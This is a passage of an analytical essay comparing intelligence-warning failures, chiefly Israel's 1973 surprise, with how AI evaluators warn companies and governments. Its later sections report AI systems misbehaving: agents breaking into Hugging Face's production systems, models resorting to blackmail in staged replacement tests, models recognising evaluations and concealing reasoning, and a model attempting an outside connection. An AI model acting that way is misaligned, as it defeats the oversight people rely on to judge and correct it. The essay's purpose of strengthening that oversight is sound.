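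Jay Clayton, the director since August, has resumed the briefings to Congress on election threats that Gabbard's office stopped in 2025. The Daily Beast reports that he also disbanded her team that declassified old files. These changes may repair much of the damage, but the next director could reverse them just as quickly.

### Office and contact, or careers and publication

Of the five meanings of distance, place in the organisation did the least to protect judgments. The CIA was a separate agency when it gave way to pressure in 1967 and 1969. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* reports that Collins's council had its offices at the CIA when Gabbard dismissed him, and that she moved it into her own building afterwards. The separate offices had not limited her power over him. British analysts sat much nearer to policymakers, and Butler found their assessments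 undistorted.

Contact had mixed effects. Helms and Tenet both saw their presidents often and both sometimes gave in, but Helms also delivered frank reports and Tenet once had a false claim removed from a speech. Nixon pressed analysts even though he could hardly bear to meet them. Knowing officials' plans seems harmless in these cases. None of them was mainly about analysts recommending a policy, although Tenet came close to doing so when he publicly supported one.

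Control of publication mattered most consistently. In 1967, in 1969 and in both countries before the Iraq war, analysts came under pressure when a government wanted to show the public that its analysts agreed. The largest distortions were in what the public heard. Letting analysts publish for themselves would help them correct a misleading account, but it would also give leaders more reason to press them beforehand. Johnson's White House cared about the numbers because of the threat of a public split.

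The effect of control over careers is harder to assess. Presidents could always dismiss a CIA director, so this power cannot explain why Johnson pressed the agency in 1967 and not in 1964. It does affect what happens to people who resist pressure. Collins lost his post after standing by his judgment, and his successors know it. Butler's remedy addresses that problem by choosing a chair in his last post, who has little to gain or lose from a prime minister. Such a chair could still agree to put his committee's name on a dossier.

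## Israel in 1973: one assessor for the whole state

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Israel's leaders had seen the two armies gather, but their intelligence service had told them that war was unlikely. In the American and British disputes over Vietnam and Iraq, governments wanted judgments that would help them in public. Israel's ministers do not seem to have asked for the reassuring assessment they got, but they had no other office to ask for a second one.

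### How military intelligence became the only assessor

Israel could not afford a large standing army, so its defence relied on reservists and depended heavily on warning to call them up in time. Calling them up too early would take workers from their jobs unnecessarily, while calling them up too late would leave a small regular force to face an invasion alone.

Aman, the army's intelligence directorate, was responsible for that warning. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, describes its rise. Its first chiefs were colonels who worked under the head of operations, as in the British army. Moshe Dayan, as chief of staff in the 1950s, made it a full department under a general. In 1963 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion forced out Isser Harel, who ran both the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and the Shin Bet, the internal security service.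 Harel had disagreed with Aman about rockets that German engineers were building in Egypt, and Ben-Gurion replaced him with Aman's director. Ben-Gurion also asked Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff, and the official Zeev Sherf to review the intelligence services. They recommended giving the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry their own research staffs and the prime minister an intelligence adviser, but nobody acted on their report.

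By 1973 Aman's research department had a monopoly on intelligence assessment in Israel. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into how the war began, called it the only body in the country engaged in intelligence research. The Mossad ran agents abroad and passed on their reports, but Prime Minister Golda Meir told her cabinet after the war that it was "not an arm for assessment" (Israel State Archives, *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*). The Foreign Ministry's research department was too weak to produce independent estimates.

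Aman's director, Major General Eli Zeira, conveyed its judgments to the country's leaders. He served under the chief of staff, David Elazar, and regularly attended meetings with Meir and Dayan, now defence minister. Ben-Gurion had reported to the cabinet on military and intelligence matters himself, but Dayan brought in senior officers to do it. In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Shlaim (1976) argues that this blurred the line between ministers' responsibilities and soldiers'.

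Gross, in *‘Odds of war lower than low’*, writes that only Aman could present information to the prime minister directly. The rule cannot have been strict, since the Mossad answered to Meir and its head, Zvi Zamir, attended her consultations. He could show her a report and argue with Zeira in her office, but he had no staff to write a competing estimate. When a judge asked him whether the Mossad had seriously discussed the chance of war, he replied that it "was not a forum for assessments".

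### The concept

Israelis call the reasoning behind Aman's estimate "the concept". As the commission set it out, it amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Egypt will not go to war until it has enough air power to strike deep into Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
2. Egypt does not have that power yet.
3. Syria will launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

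If all three are true, neither country will attack soon. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren 2023) traces the first premise to documents and discussions that Ashraf Marwan passed to the Mossad. Marwan was the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a confidant of his successor, Anwar Sadat. He described what Sadat thought he needed, and Israeli analysts could check his account against the weapons that reached Egypt.

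During 1972 Sadat changed his plan to a limited war in which his troops would cross the canal, hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and force the great powers to start negotiations. He did not need to bomb Israeli airfields for that. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* adds that Israeli analysts assumed Arab leaders would not start a war they could not win, and measured winning by territory. Sadat could lose on the battlefield and still get what he wanted through negotiations.

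Analysts also disagreed about the second premise. They argued over whether Soviet Scud missiles, which could reach Israeli cities, had arrived in Egypt and who controlled them, and concluded that the missiles were probably not yet available. Oren writes that the Scuds had been there since early summer, but Marwan told Zamir on the eve of the war that Egypt's surface-to-surface missiles were not fully operational. If Marwan was right, Egypt attacked while it still lacked the means, so the main fault was in the first premise.

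Aman read the signs of war through these premises:

| What Israel observed | How Aman explained it |
|---|---|
| Egyptian forces massing along the canal | a large exercise, like those of earlier years |
| Syrian forces moving up to the Golan | defence, or a show of strength after Israel shot down Syrian planes in mid-September |
| Soviet advisers' families leaving Syria | no clear explanation, and no change in the estimate |
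| Marwan's reports that war was near | a source whose reliability Zeira doubted |

Some of these readings were reasonable on their own. An army preparing for an exercise and an army preparing for war both move troops to the canal. If the build-up was equally likely in either case, and Aman's "low probability" meant 5 percent, an analyst who saw it should have stayed at 5 percent. But if Soviet families were ten times as likely to leave before a war as before an exercise, their departure should have raised the probability of war to about one in three. These figures are invented, but the reasoning explains why the report of the departure troubled Zeira. He kept his estimate, though he later testified that he had no clear explanation for the report. The commission added that the Egyptian and Syrian deployments were of unprecedented size, so even the build-up should have raised the estimate somewhat.

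### Two alarms that came to nothing

In November 1972 the Mossad reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Meir called a consultation on 1 December, and Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes it from the minutes. Zeira put the chance of an attempt to cross the canal "close to zero". Elazar accepted this but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat "can do illogical and stupid things". Zamir doubted both men's evaluations, but he too expected only local incidents and "a small war".

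Two days later, several ministers told the full cabinet that it should rely less on logical analysis to judge the danger. Dayan accepted the logic of Zeira's assessment but thought Egypt might open fire at any time. Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." In the following weeks Sadat postponed the plan, and the ceasefire held.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* recounts that on 24 April 1973 Zeira told ministers about new reports of war within a month. Zeira himself remained calm. Shalom (2024) summarises the argument usually attributed to the military, that Egypt's leaders knew Israel was stronger and feared a crushing defeat. Elazar was less confident and put the army into a state of readiness, known as Blue-White, that lasted into August. He spent money on preparations and formed new units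 earlier than planned. Egypt held a large exercise in May, and no war followed.

The episode strengthened Zeira's reputation and made Elazar's precautions look wasteful. It should have affected both judgments less, because one quiet summer was likely whether the chance of war had been 5 percent or 40 percent. Sadat could also call off an attack whenever he saw Israel getting ready. Oren argues that if Israel had mobilised in October, Sadat could have cancelled the attack, mocked the Israelis for panicking and waited for another chance.

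By October, Egypt had staged this kind of build-up three times, in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, and each uneventful exercise made the next one more useful as cover. Zeira told the commission that an officer who looks at such a build-up "for the fourth time" takes it as evidence of a drill. Ginsburg reports this in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, from testimony that Israel declassified 40 years later.

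### The last twelve days

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan met Meir secretly and told her that the Syrian army was in "pre-jump positions". His information came from a senior Syrian officer, who did not know the date of the attack. The Egyptian and Syrian general staffs did not approve that date until 3 October.

Some Israeli officers drew the right conclusion from the evidence they had. The head of naval intelligence followed changes in the Egyptian fleet and thought they pointed to war. The intelligence officer of the army's Northern Command thought the same about the Syrian reinforcements, although nobody had told him about Hussein's visit. Neither judgment reached the political leaders.

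On the morning of Friday 5 October, Zeira told the General Staff that the odds of a coordinated attack were "lower than low". According to minutes described by Israel National News, he also said he did not know why 11 Russian transport planes had landed in Egypt and Syria. Elazar nevertheless put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, as *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* recounts. He did not call up the reserves. At noon Meir held an urgent meeting in Tel Aviv and invited only the ministers who lived there. She did not invite Moshe Kol, who was an hour away and was one of those who had questioned Aman's logic in December.

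At 4:45 that afternoon Aman received an intercepted message, later nicknamed "golden", that warned of war. In The Times of Israel's view, it should have changed the estimate. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, Aman's research chief, Brigadier General Arie Shalev, later wrote to the commission that Zeira had ordered a delay in circulating crucial intelligence that arrived on the night of Yom Kippur. Shalev was defending himself to the people who would decide his future, so the letter is not neutral evidence.

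That night Zamir met Marwan in London. Marwan put the chance of an attack the next day at 99 percent, leaving one percent in case Sadat changed his mind. He described the plan in detail, including the movement of two more divisions from Cairo to the front (Israel State Archives, *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*). He also suggested that Israel might prevent the war by announcing on the radio that it knew about the plan. Zamir passed the idea on, but the government did not take it up.

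Meir's military secretary telephoned her promptly, at 3:50 on Saturday morning, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Zamir complained in 2013 that the same secretary had withheld one of his messages from Meir for ten hours. That is hard to reconcile with the prompt call, so he may have meant an earlier message.

At 8:05 Meir met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two other ministers. Elazar wanted a broad call-up and a pre-emptive strike. Dayan wanted a partial call-up and no strike. Zeira still argued that the Egyptians and Syrians knew they would lose, according to Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War*. Meir backed Elazar on the call-up but decided against the strike, because she expected to need American weapons and did not want Washington to think Israel had started the war. The commission records that Aman had given 18:00 as the hour of attack. The sirens went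 off shortly before 14:00, while the full cabinet was still in session.

### The devices that Zeira did not switch on

Israel had planted battery-powered listening devices in Egypt to detect preparations for an attack. In 1972 the head of Aman's signals unit assured Meir that they would give warning, and leaders thought of them as an insurance policy. From June 1973 Aman used them only occasionally, with a maintenance test of a few hours every few weeks, so that the Egyptians would not find them. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that only Zeira could order their activation.

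Colonel Menachem Digli, a senior Aman officer, told the commission that he asked Zeira to switch them on two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday of the last week. Digli did not expect war, but he thought the situation was unusual and that Israel should use everything it had. Zeira refused until midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the attack. Other accounts mention a few hours of operation earlier that week, which picked up nothing unusual.

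Zeira told the commission that the devices were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. He did not think they were wrong, so he did not use the devices and went without the evidence most likely to refute their estimate.

Elazar and Dayan appear to have believed that the devices were working. If so, the devices' silence would have reassured them. In *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph calls this misunderstanding the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to call up the reserves in time. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan’s Voice*, examines whether Zeira misled his superiors on purpose, which remains unsettled. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Bar-Joseph thinks Zeira's reasons will probably remain a mystery, though a psychological study found that Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity and great confidence in Israel's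 strength.

Whether or not Zeira lied, the arrangement was bad because one man produced the estimate, controlled the best means of testing it and decided what his superiors learned about the test. Dayan or Elazar could have asked directly, for example, when the devices had last been on and for how long.

### What the Agranat Commission decided

Meir at first resisted an immediate inquiry, but on 18 November 1973 the cabinet asked for one limited to the intelligence in the days before the war, the decisions that followed from it, and the fighting until Israel had contained the attack. Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, chaired the panel of five. The other members were another judge, the state comptroller and two former chiefs of staff, including Yadin, whose 1963 report had not been acted on. The panel heard 58 witnesses and issued its first report on 1 April 1974.

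The commission blamed Aman above all. Zeira and Shalev had clung to the concept after it was obsolete, and so misread the warnings of the final days. Zeira had also promised the army that he could always give enough notice for an orderly call-up, and the commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had built its defence plans on that promise and had no detailed plan for regular troops alone to stop an all-out attack on both fronts.

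The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev, Elazar and the head of the Southern Command, along with more junior intelligence officers. It spared Meir and Dayan. It said Dayan was not obliged to order precautions beyond those his generals recommended, and it left the question of ministers' parliamentary responsibility to the politicians.

Elazar protested that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different criteria, and he had a point. It faulted him for not recommending a partial call-up at the beginning of the week, even though he was hearing the same calm estimate that it accepted as an excuse for Dayan. The best defence of the distinction is that proposing a call-up was part of Elazar's job, while a defence minister is not expected to act as a second chief of staff. But Dayan, himself a former chief of staff, was well able to ask for more. The public did not accept the distinction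 either, and Meir announced her resignation on 10 April.

Shlaim lists the commission's remedies for the intelligence services:

- a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, with a small and able team
- an independent research department in the Foreign Ministry
- clear rules for sending raw reports to the various research units and to ministers
- a reformed Aman that would concentrate on military questions and pass on disagreements among its analysts
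- an evaluation unit inside the Mossad.

Zeira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, added a Review Department inside Aman, usually called the devil's advocate, to argue against the prevailing estimate. The department's head has reported directly to Aman's director since the mid-1980s. This gets objections to the director quickly, but it doesn't take them outside Aman, the organisation whose work the department criticises.

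Yadin had proposed three of the five remedies ten years earlier: the adviser and the research staffs for the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry. These three may still have been right, but they did not come from a fresh study of what went wrong in 1973, and nobody had asked whether the Mossad would have reached a different conclusion with a research staff.

### Did the leaders already know enough?

Oren argues that the commission protected the politicians. On his account, Meir, Dayan and Elazar set aside Aman's "low probability" estimate about 36 hours before the war and assumed that it might come. They asked Washington to calm the Arabs and the Soviets and put the regular army on alert, but did not call up the reserves. With an election weeks away, they thought that acting on the signs would be worse than waiting. They also trusted the regular army to hold the line. Oren considers this faith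 in the army the real concept, and thinks that a second estimate from the Mossad would not have changed it.

Oren also accuses the panel of bias. He writes that Yadin had checked with Meir's confidants whether she would make him a minister, just hours before agreeing to serve. Some members later admitted that they had wanted to keep the government stable. Oren is a columnist arguing a case, but even he thinks Yadin's idea of several assessors was sensible.

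Tikvah's *No Surprise* (2023) gives the opposing view, that surprise was the key element of the war. The events of Saturday morning support this. Meir approved a large call-up within hours of Marwan's warning, over Dayan's objection. She still had an election ahead and the same faith in the army, but she acted as soon as the danger seemed certain. A firm warning on Thursday would probably have led her to call up the reserves that day.

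But the leaders did not need certainty to act. Elazar had called an attack in December 1972 "a low probability, but it is a possibility", and even a low probability is a good reason to prepare when the possible loss is enormous. On the Friday they underestimated the loss as well as the probability, because they believed a surprise would be painful but bearable. Aman was responsible for estimating the odds, but the army and the ministers had to judge whether a few regular brigades could hold out without reserves. Zeira's promise of ample notice connects the two mistakes, since a commander who expects such notice has little reason to study what happens without it.

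### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Because of Aman's monopoly on assessment, naval and Northern Command intelligence had no way to put their better judgment before Meir. Dayan told the commission that he had "never once heard an estimate that disputed" Zeira's. But he had heard Zamir question Zeira in December 1972, although Zamir's own forecast was not very different. Foreign intelligence did not provide an independent second opinion either, because the Americans, who also thought war was unlikely, had relied largely on Aman.

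Closeness did harm less through politicization, as Kent feared, than through leaders deferring to the warner. Shlaim blames political domination of intelligence as well as the monopoly. But Meir and Dayan were more worried than Zeira in December 1972, and he did not adjust his estimate to match. The commission described him as highly regarded by his superiors, very self-confident and ready to act as "final arbiter" in intelligence matters. He had held the post for only a year, yet his superiors left him decisions that belonged to them. He decided how much warning the army could count on, and he judged that the risk of losing the devices outweighed the risk of war.

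The deepest problem was a belief that soldiers, analysts and ministers had shared since Israel beat three Arab armies in six days in 1967. Shlaim points out that the official theory of "secure borders" held that any attack on the 1967 lines would fail and that the enemy would therefore not try. Aman's concept was a more detailed version of what the government already thought. Breaking up a monopoly on assessment helps when someone with a different view cannot be heard, but much less when the rival assessors have all learned the same lesson from the same victory.

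Later experience gives this some support. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to start peace talks, Aman still thought the visit might be part of a deception, although the reforms were under way by then. Amos Yadlin, a later head of Aman, said in 2013 that the trauma of 1973 had made its analysts hesitant and too focused on warning of war.

### The remedies and 7 October 2023

Fifty years after the Yom Kippur War, Israel had several assessors. The Mossad had analysts, the Shin Bet had its own responsibility for Gaza, a national security council advised the prime minister, and the devil's advocate office was still operating. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

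Israeli reasoning before the Hamas attack resembled the 1973 concept. Officials believed that Hamas preferred to govern Gaza and collect the economic benefits of calm, and that it could not break through the fence on a large scale. Aman had obtained a Hamas plan for such an assault more than a year earlier, but officers treated it as an aspiration. According to press reports, an analyst in Aman's signals unit warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise matched the plan, and a superior dismissed the idea. The night before the attack, Israeli officers noticed that Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. Hamas had done this before without attacking, so the sign seemed ambiguous, as Egypt's repeated exercises had in 1973.

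The Shin Bet and Aman were separate organisations with different sources and chiefs, yet both concluded that Hamas was deterred. This is the best evidence that the 1974 remedies were aimed at only one of the faults. The remedies may still have been useful, since nobody can count the errors that rival assessors have caught since then. The Mossad's analysts also had little to do with Gaza, so Israel had two main assessors on this subject, not four.

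Aman had sent Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu a different kind of warning in several letters between March and July 2023. Its research chief, Amit Saar, wrote that Israel's enemies saw the bitter domestic conflict over the government's plan to weaken the courts as a historic moment of weakness. After the letters became public, Netanyahu's office replied that none of them contained a warning of an attack from Gaza and that Aman had judged Hamas to be deterred. Both accounts can be true, because the letters were strategic warnings that mostly concerned Iran and its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon. They gave Netanyahu a reason to re-examine Israel's defences, but not to start with the Gaza fence.

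Unlike Zeira's estimates, the letters linked the danger to the government's most disputed policy, the court plan, so ministers could take them as officers' advocacy against it. An analyst who thinks a domestic policy is encouraging the enemy has to say so, but doing so makes him easier to discount.

As in 1974, the professionals were the first to leave. The head of Aman resigned in 2024 and the chief of staff in 2025, and the government moved to dismiss the head of the Shin Bet. The army and the Shin Bet investigated themselves and admitted failure. By the end of 2025 Netanyahu's government had still refused to appoint a state commission of inquiry. The president of the Supreme Court would choose the members of such a commission, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had given preliminary approval to a bill that would let politicians choose the investigators instead. Meir's cabinet had limited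 what the Agranat panel could investigate, but it let a judge choose the members.

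## What carries over from intelligence to AI and what does not

An AI company deciding whether to release a model is like a minister who has received a warning, except that the company also built the model the warning is about and holds most of the evidence. No minister or president in the intelligence debate combined those roles, so some lessons of that debate may not hold for AI.

### Writers who have made the comparison

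Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt "indications and warning", the method intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. They list seven kinds of behaviour that could precede a loss of human control, including deception, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. They call such a behaviour an indicator while it is theoretical and an indication once it has been documented. Their scale runs from level 0, with no indications, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. At level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests.

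The scale lets officials follow the danger without reading the research. But it grades evidence largely by where it turned up, which makes an incident in July 2026 hard to grade. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test setting suggests level 1, but the systems the agents entered were real.

Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, compares such incidents with the signs that preceded the September 11 attacks. In 2023, she urged companies to think about regulating themselves, according to VOA's *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI*. By August 2026, in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, she wanted the government to convene a weekly council of the companies' technical leaders and senior intelligence officials. The council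 would write a classified assessment of what the incidents might mean taken together, and one White House official would be accountable for what happened next.

That would make someone responsible for each warning. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that no single office in government or in large companies has that authority. But the companies would still choose which incidents to bring unless the law required them to report.

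Other writers borrow analytical methods from intelligence work. *Taha Iqbal's quick takes* compares models that game their tests to governments that hide their capabilities, and says intelligence services solved the problem of hidden capabilities by combining independent signals. That overstates their success, since several countries' services wrongly concluded that Iraq was hiding banned weapons.

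*From benchmark to threat model using capability trajectories* argues that assessors should concentrate on a model's capability because its intent, unlike a foreign army's, is too ambiguous to weigh alongside it. In 1973 Aman mistakenly watched for a capability that Sadat had decided he did not need, so evaluators also have to ask which abilities the harm they fear would require. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that the answer depends on where people use a model, since a logistics system poses different risks in a defence ministry and in a hospital. It recommends intelligence techniques such as checking key assumptions. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), few AI risk assessors use such structured techniques yet.

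These writers do not ask how close evaluators should be to the company, so any answer has to be inferred from the intelligence cases and what researchers know about AI testing.

### What the two settings share

In both intelligence and AI, the warner has less power than the decision-maker. A president can dismiss an intelligence chief, and an AI company can cut off an outsider's access to its models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who probe models also risk legal threats. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), safety teams inside the companies face pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date. Kent's case for protecting warners from the people they warn therefore seems at least as strong in AI.

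Evaluators, like analysts, work from partial evidence. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that tests cannot establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. An evaluator who fails to get working attack code out of a model may have prompted it badly. This similarity is a reason for evaluators to work closely with the company, because its engineers probably know best how to get the most out of the model.

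Companies also commit themselves to a course of action. CNAS (2026), a think tank, cites projections that leading US companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year, and says they are racing to ship models and win customers to justify the spending. That resembles the public commitment that Rovner links to pressure on analysts. An AI company also has investors, customers and regulators to satisfy, and Brundage and colleagues expect that passing an audit will help companies win government contracts. By Rovner's reasoning, the more valuable an evaluator's approval is to a company, the more reason the company has to pressure the evaluator. This favours keeping evaluators at a distance from companies, at least in who controls publication.

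The commitment has limits. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a coordinated slowdown. But a company that will slow down only if its rivals do is still committed for now.

A warning that looks false damages the warner's credibility. Researchers at Anthropic reported that models used blackmail in staged scenarios where they faced replacement, and critics said the scenarios had steered the models towards it. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that his team had always made clear the scenarios were staged and was not necessarily to blame for misreadings. The UK AI Security Institute had criticised tests of this kind, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, felt that people were unfairly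 lumping his team's work in with the rest. One evaluator's apparent overstatement can therefore damage another's reputation.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht fears that evaluations will lose their place in policy, partly because people misread them and partly because inaction after a worrying result becomes normal. Kent described a similar cycle in which officials became hardened to frequent warnings. Personal contact between evaluators and policymakers may help. In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a RAND researcher warns that a policymaker may have about a minute for a one-page summary. That summary could easily leave out that the researchers staged the scenario, and an evaluator in the room could point this out.

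### What differs

| Feature | Intelligence | AI | What it does to the value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | usually a foreign power | the decision-maker's own product | raises the value of outside control over publication, but also of early contact |
| Holder of the evidence | the enemy hides it, and agencies collect it by their own means | the company, which can share or withhold it | raises the value of close access |
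| Paymaster | the government | sometimes the company that the evaluator assesses | raises the value of separate funding |
| Publication | mostly the government's choice | open to outside evaluators, unless they have agreed to limits | makes distance more useful, because a warner can go round the decision-maker |
| Repetition | a crisis happens once | evaluators can rerun a test, though the model may recognise it | raises the value of close access |

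An AI company can change the model it is warned about, whereas a minister cannot change a foreign army's plans. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release, which the developers then addressed. Evaluators need access before release to do this. Kendall wanted analysts to identify causes that their own side could influence, and in AI the company being warned controls the main cause, its own model. But the warning is also less welcome to executives, because it implies that their own staff built something unsafe, while Aman's reports on Egyptian tanks did not imply that anyone in the cabinet was at fault.

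Distance from decision-makers is useful to AI evaluators in a way it seldom was to intelligence analysts, because evaluators can publish findings that executives have ignored. Other evaluators can then check those findings. But detailed findings may also help attackers, so developers already withhold some details of chemical and biological threats.

Government testing may become more secret. President Trump ordered departments in June 2026 to develop a classified process for measuring AI's cyber abilities, according to a congressman's statement in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). A speaker in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* blames classification for much of what went wrong at Pearl Harbor, where the information existed but did not reach the right people in time. Evaluators who work in secret will be closer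 to the intelligence analyst's position than the table suggests.

AI evaluators should have a great advantage over intelligence analysts because they can repeat their tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction r of its runs and evaluators run n independent tests. The chance that they never see it is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 in 1,000 and they run 3,000 tests, the chance is about 5 percent, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence that the behaviour is rarer than 1 in 1,000.

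But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite evidence that some models change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. If a model recognises a fraction q of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance of seeing nothing becomes (1 − r(1 − q))ⁿ. If it recognises nine tests in ten, evaluators would see nothing about 74 percent of the time, as if they had run only 300 tests. If it recognises every test, running more does not help.

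If a model can recognise tests, evaluators would learn more from its behaviour in real use or from its internal workings. The developer holds most of this material, so close access becomes more valuable. Access would not solve the problem completely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite cases of models concealing their reasoning from the tools researchers use to inspect it.

Repetition also affects when to warn. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst's choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more. An AI evaluator can nearly always run one more test, and may still be testing when the model is released.

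### Whether developers have a monopoly

AI developers do not have a monopoly on assessment like Aman's, because many outside researchers could assess a model if they had the evidence. The Mossad had evidence but no staff to assess it. Israel's inquiry proposed more research departments as the remedy, but in AI these would do little if they all worked from material that the company had selected.

A developer's control over outside testing depends on how it releases the model, because outsiders who can run a model on their own machines need no permission to test it. Cohere, a Canadian AI firm, reported that a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China during testing. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026), Cohere said the attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Two US senators who cited the case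 noted that it did not establish malice, the article adds. Cohere competes with Qwen's developer, so it has a motive to publicise faults, but anyone else who can run the model can repeat the test.

If a company offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders can query the model but cannot inspect how it works or what it does for other customers. If the model is unreleased or used only inside the company, the developer in effect has a monopoly, because it decides whether anyone else may test the model.

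Even an AI developer may lack the evidence it needs to give a warning. Easterly writes that Hugging Face contained the July intrusion, and that OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. Anyone relying on OpenAI for a warning during those days would not have received one.

Adan and colleagues examine who can evaluate AI without depending on others' goodwill. An independent evaluator, in their definition, can use its own judgment and report without undue influence, run and repeat its tests, and keep going over time. They studied 12 African projects and the three published joint tests by the ten members of an international network of safety institutes. African teams that designed an evaluation but relied on others for computing power or model access were at most partially independent. Uhura, for example, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in African languages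 with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for a model provider.

In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that either Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Canada is a wealthy country, so national wealth cannot fully explain who ran the models. Adan and colleagues concede that part of the pattern follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. They also cannot tell whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

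The two projects rated highly independent studied speech recognition and sentiment analysis on computers that the teams owned or paid for. Testing the most advanced models costs far more, so these projects show little about whether outsiders could do it on their own terms. None of the 12 projects documented access to a company's model before release, which means their findings came too late to affect the release decision.

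The possible checkers of unreleased models are governments, rival companies and outside organisations, all of which need the developer's consent or a law that compels access. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the US center will test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, but that some companies have hesitated to share sensitive information with the White House. OpenAI and Anthropic have the skill to assess each other's systems and have done so, but each knows that the other will assess it in return. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside organisations depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

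Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several members of the group work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, which gives them a reason to promote auditing. Their admission that today's audits cannot rule out deception is more credible because they have less reason to make it.

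An evaluator who works with several companies can also notice a danger that each company sees only in part. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) describes how legal and cultural barriers stopped American agencies from sharing information before September 11, and AI companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public supervision, partly to keep any one institution from having too much power over oversight.

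Several auditors could still all reach the same wrong conclusion, as Israel's two main assessors of Hamas did in 2023. Leicht thinks evaluators are too entangled with the wider AI safety movement. If so, they may agree about a model because they started from the same assumptions, even if no company has influenced them.

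## Government AI safety institutes and the ministers they serve

In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complained in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies developing it. He argued that companies should not assess their own work and that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, but he promised not to rush to regulate. A week later, in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, he announced that governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing models before release. The British and American institutes therefore began with the job of warning their governments but no legal power over the companies.

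### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The institute tells the company that made the model about the gaps, and the company tries to fix them. AISI also briefs Britain's national security agencies and publishes much of its research.

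AISI has been unusually close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists both titles. Kent would have liked that Leung could tell the testers what the prime minister was about to decide, but he would have worried that she might come to share the prime minister's wishes.

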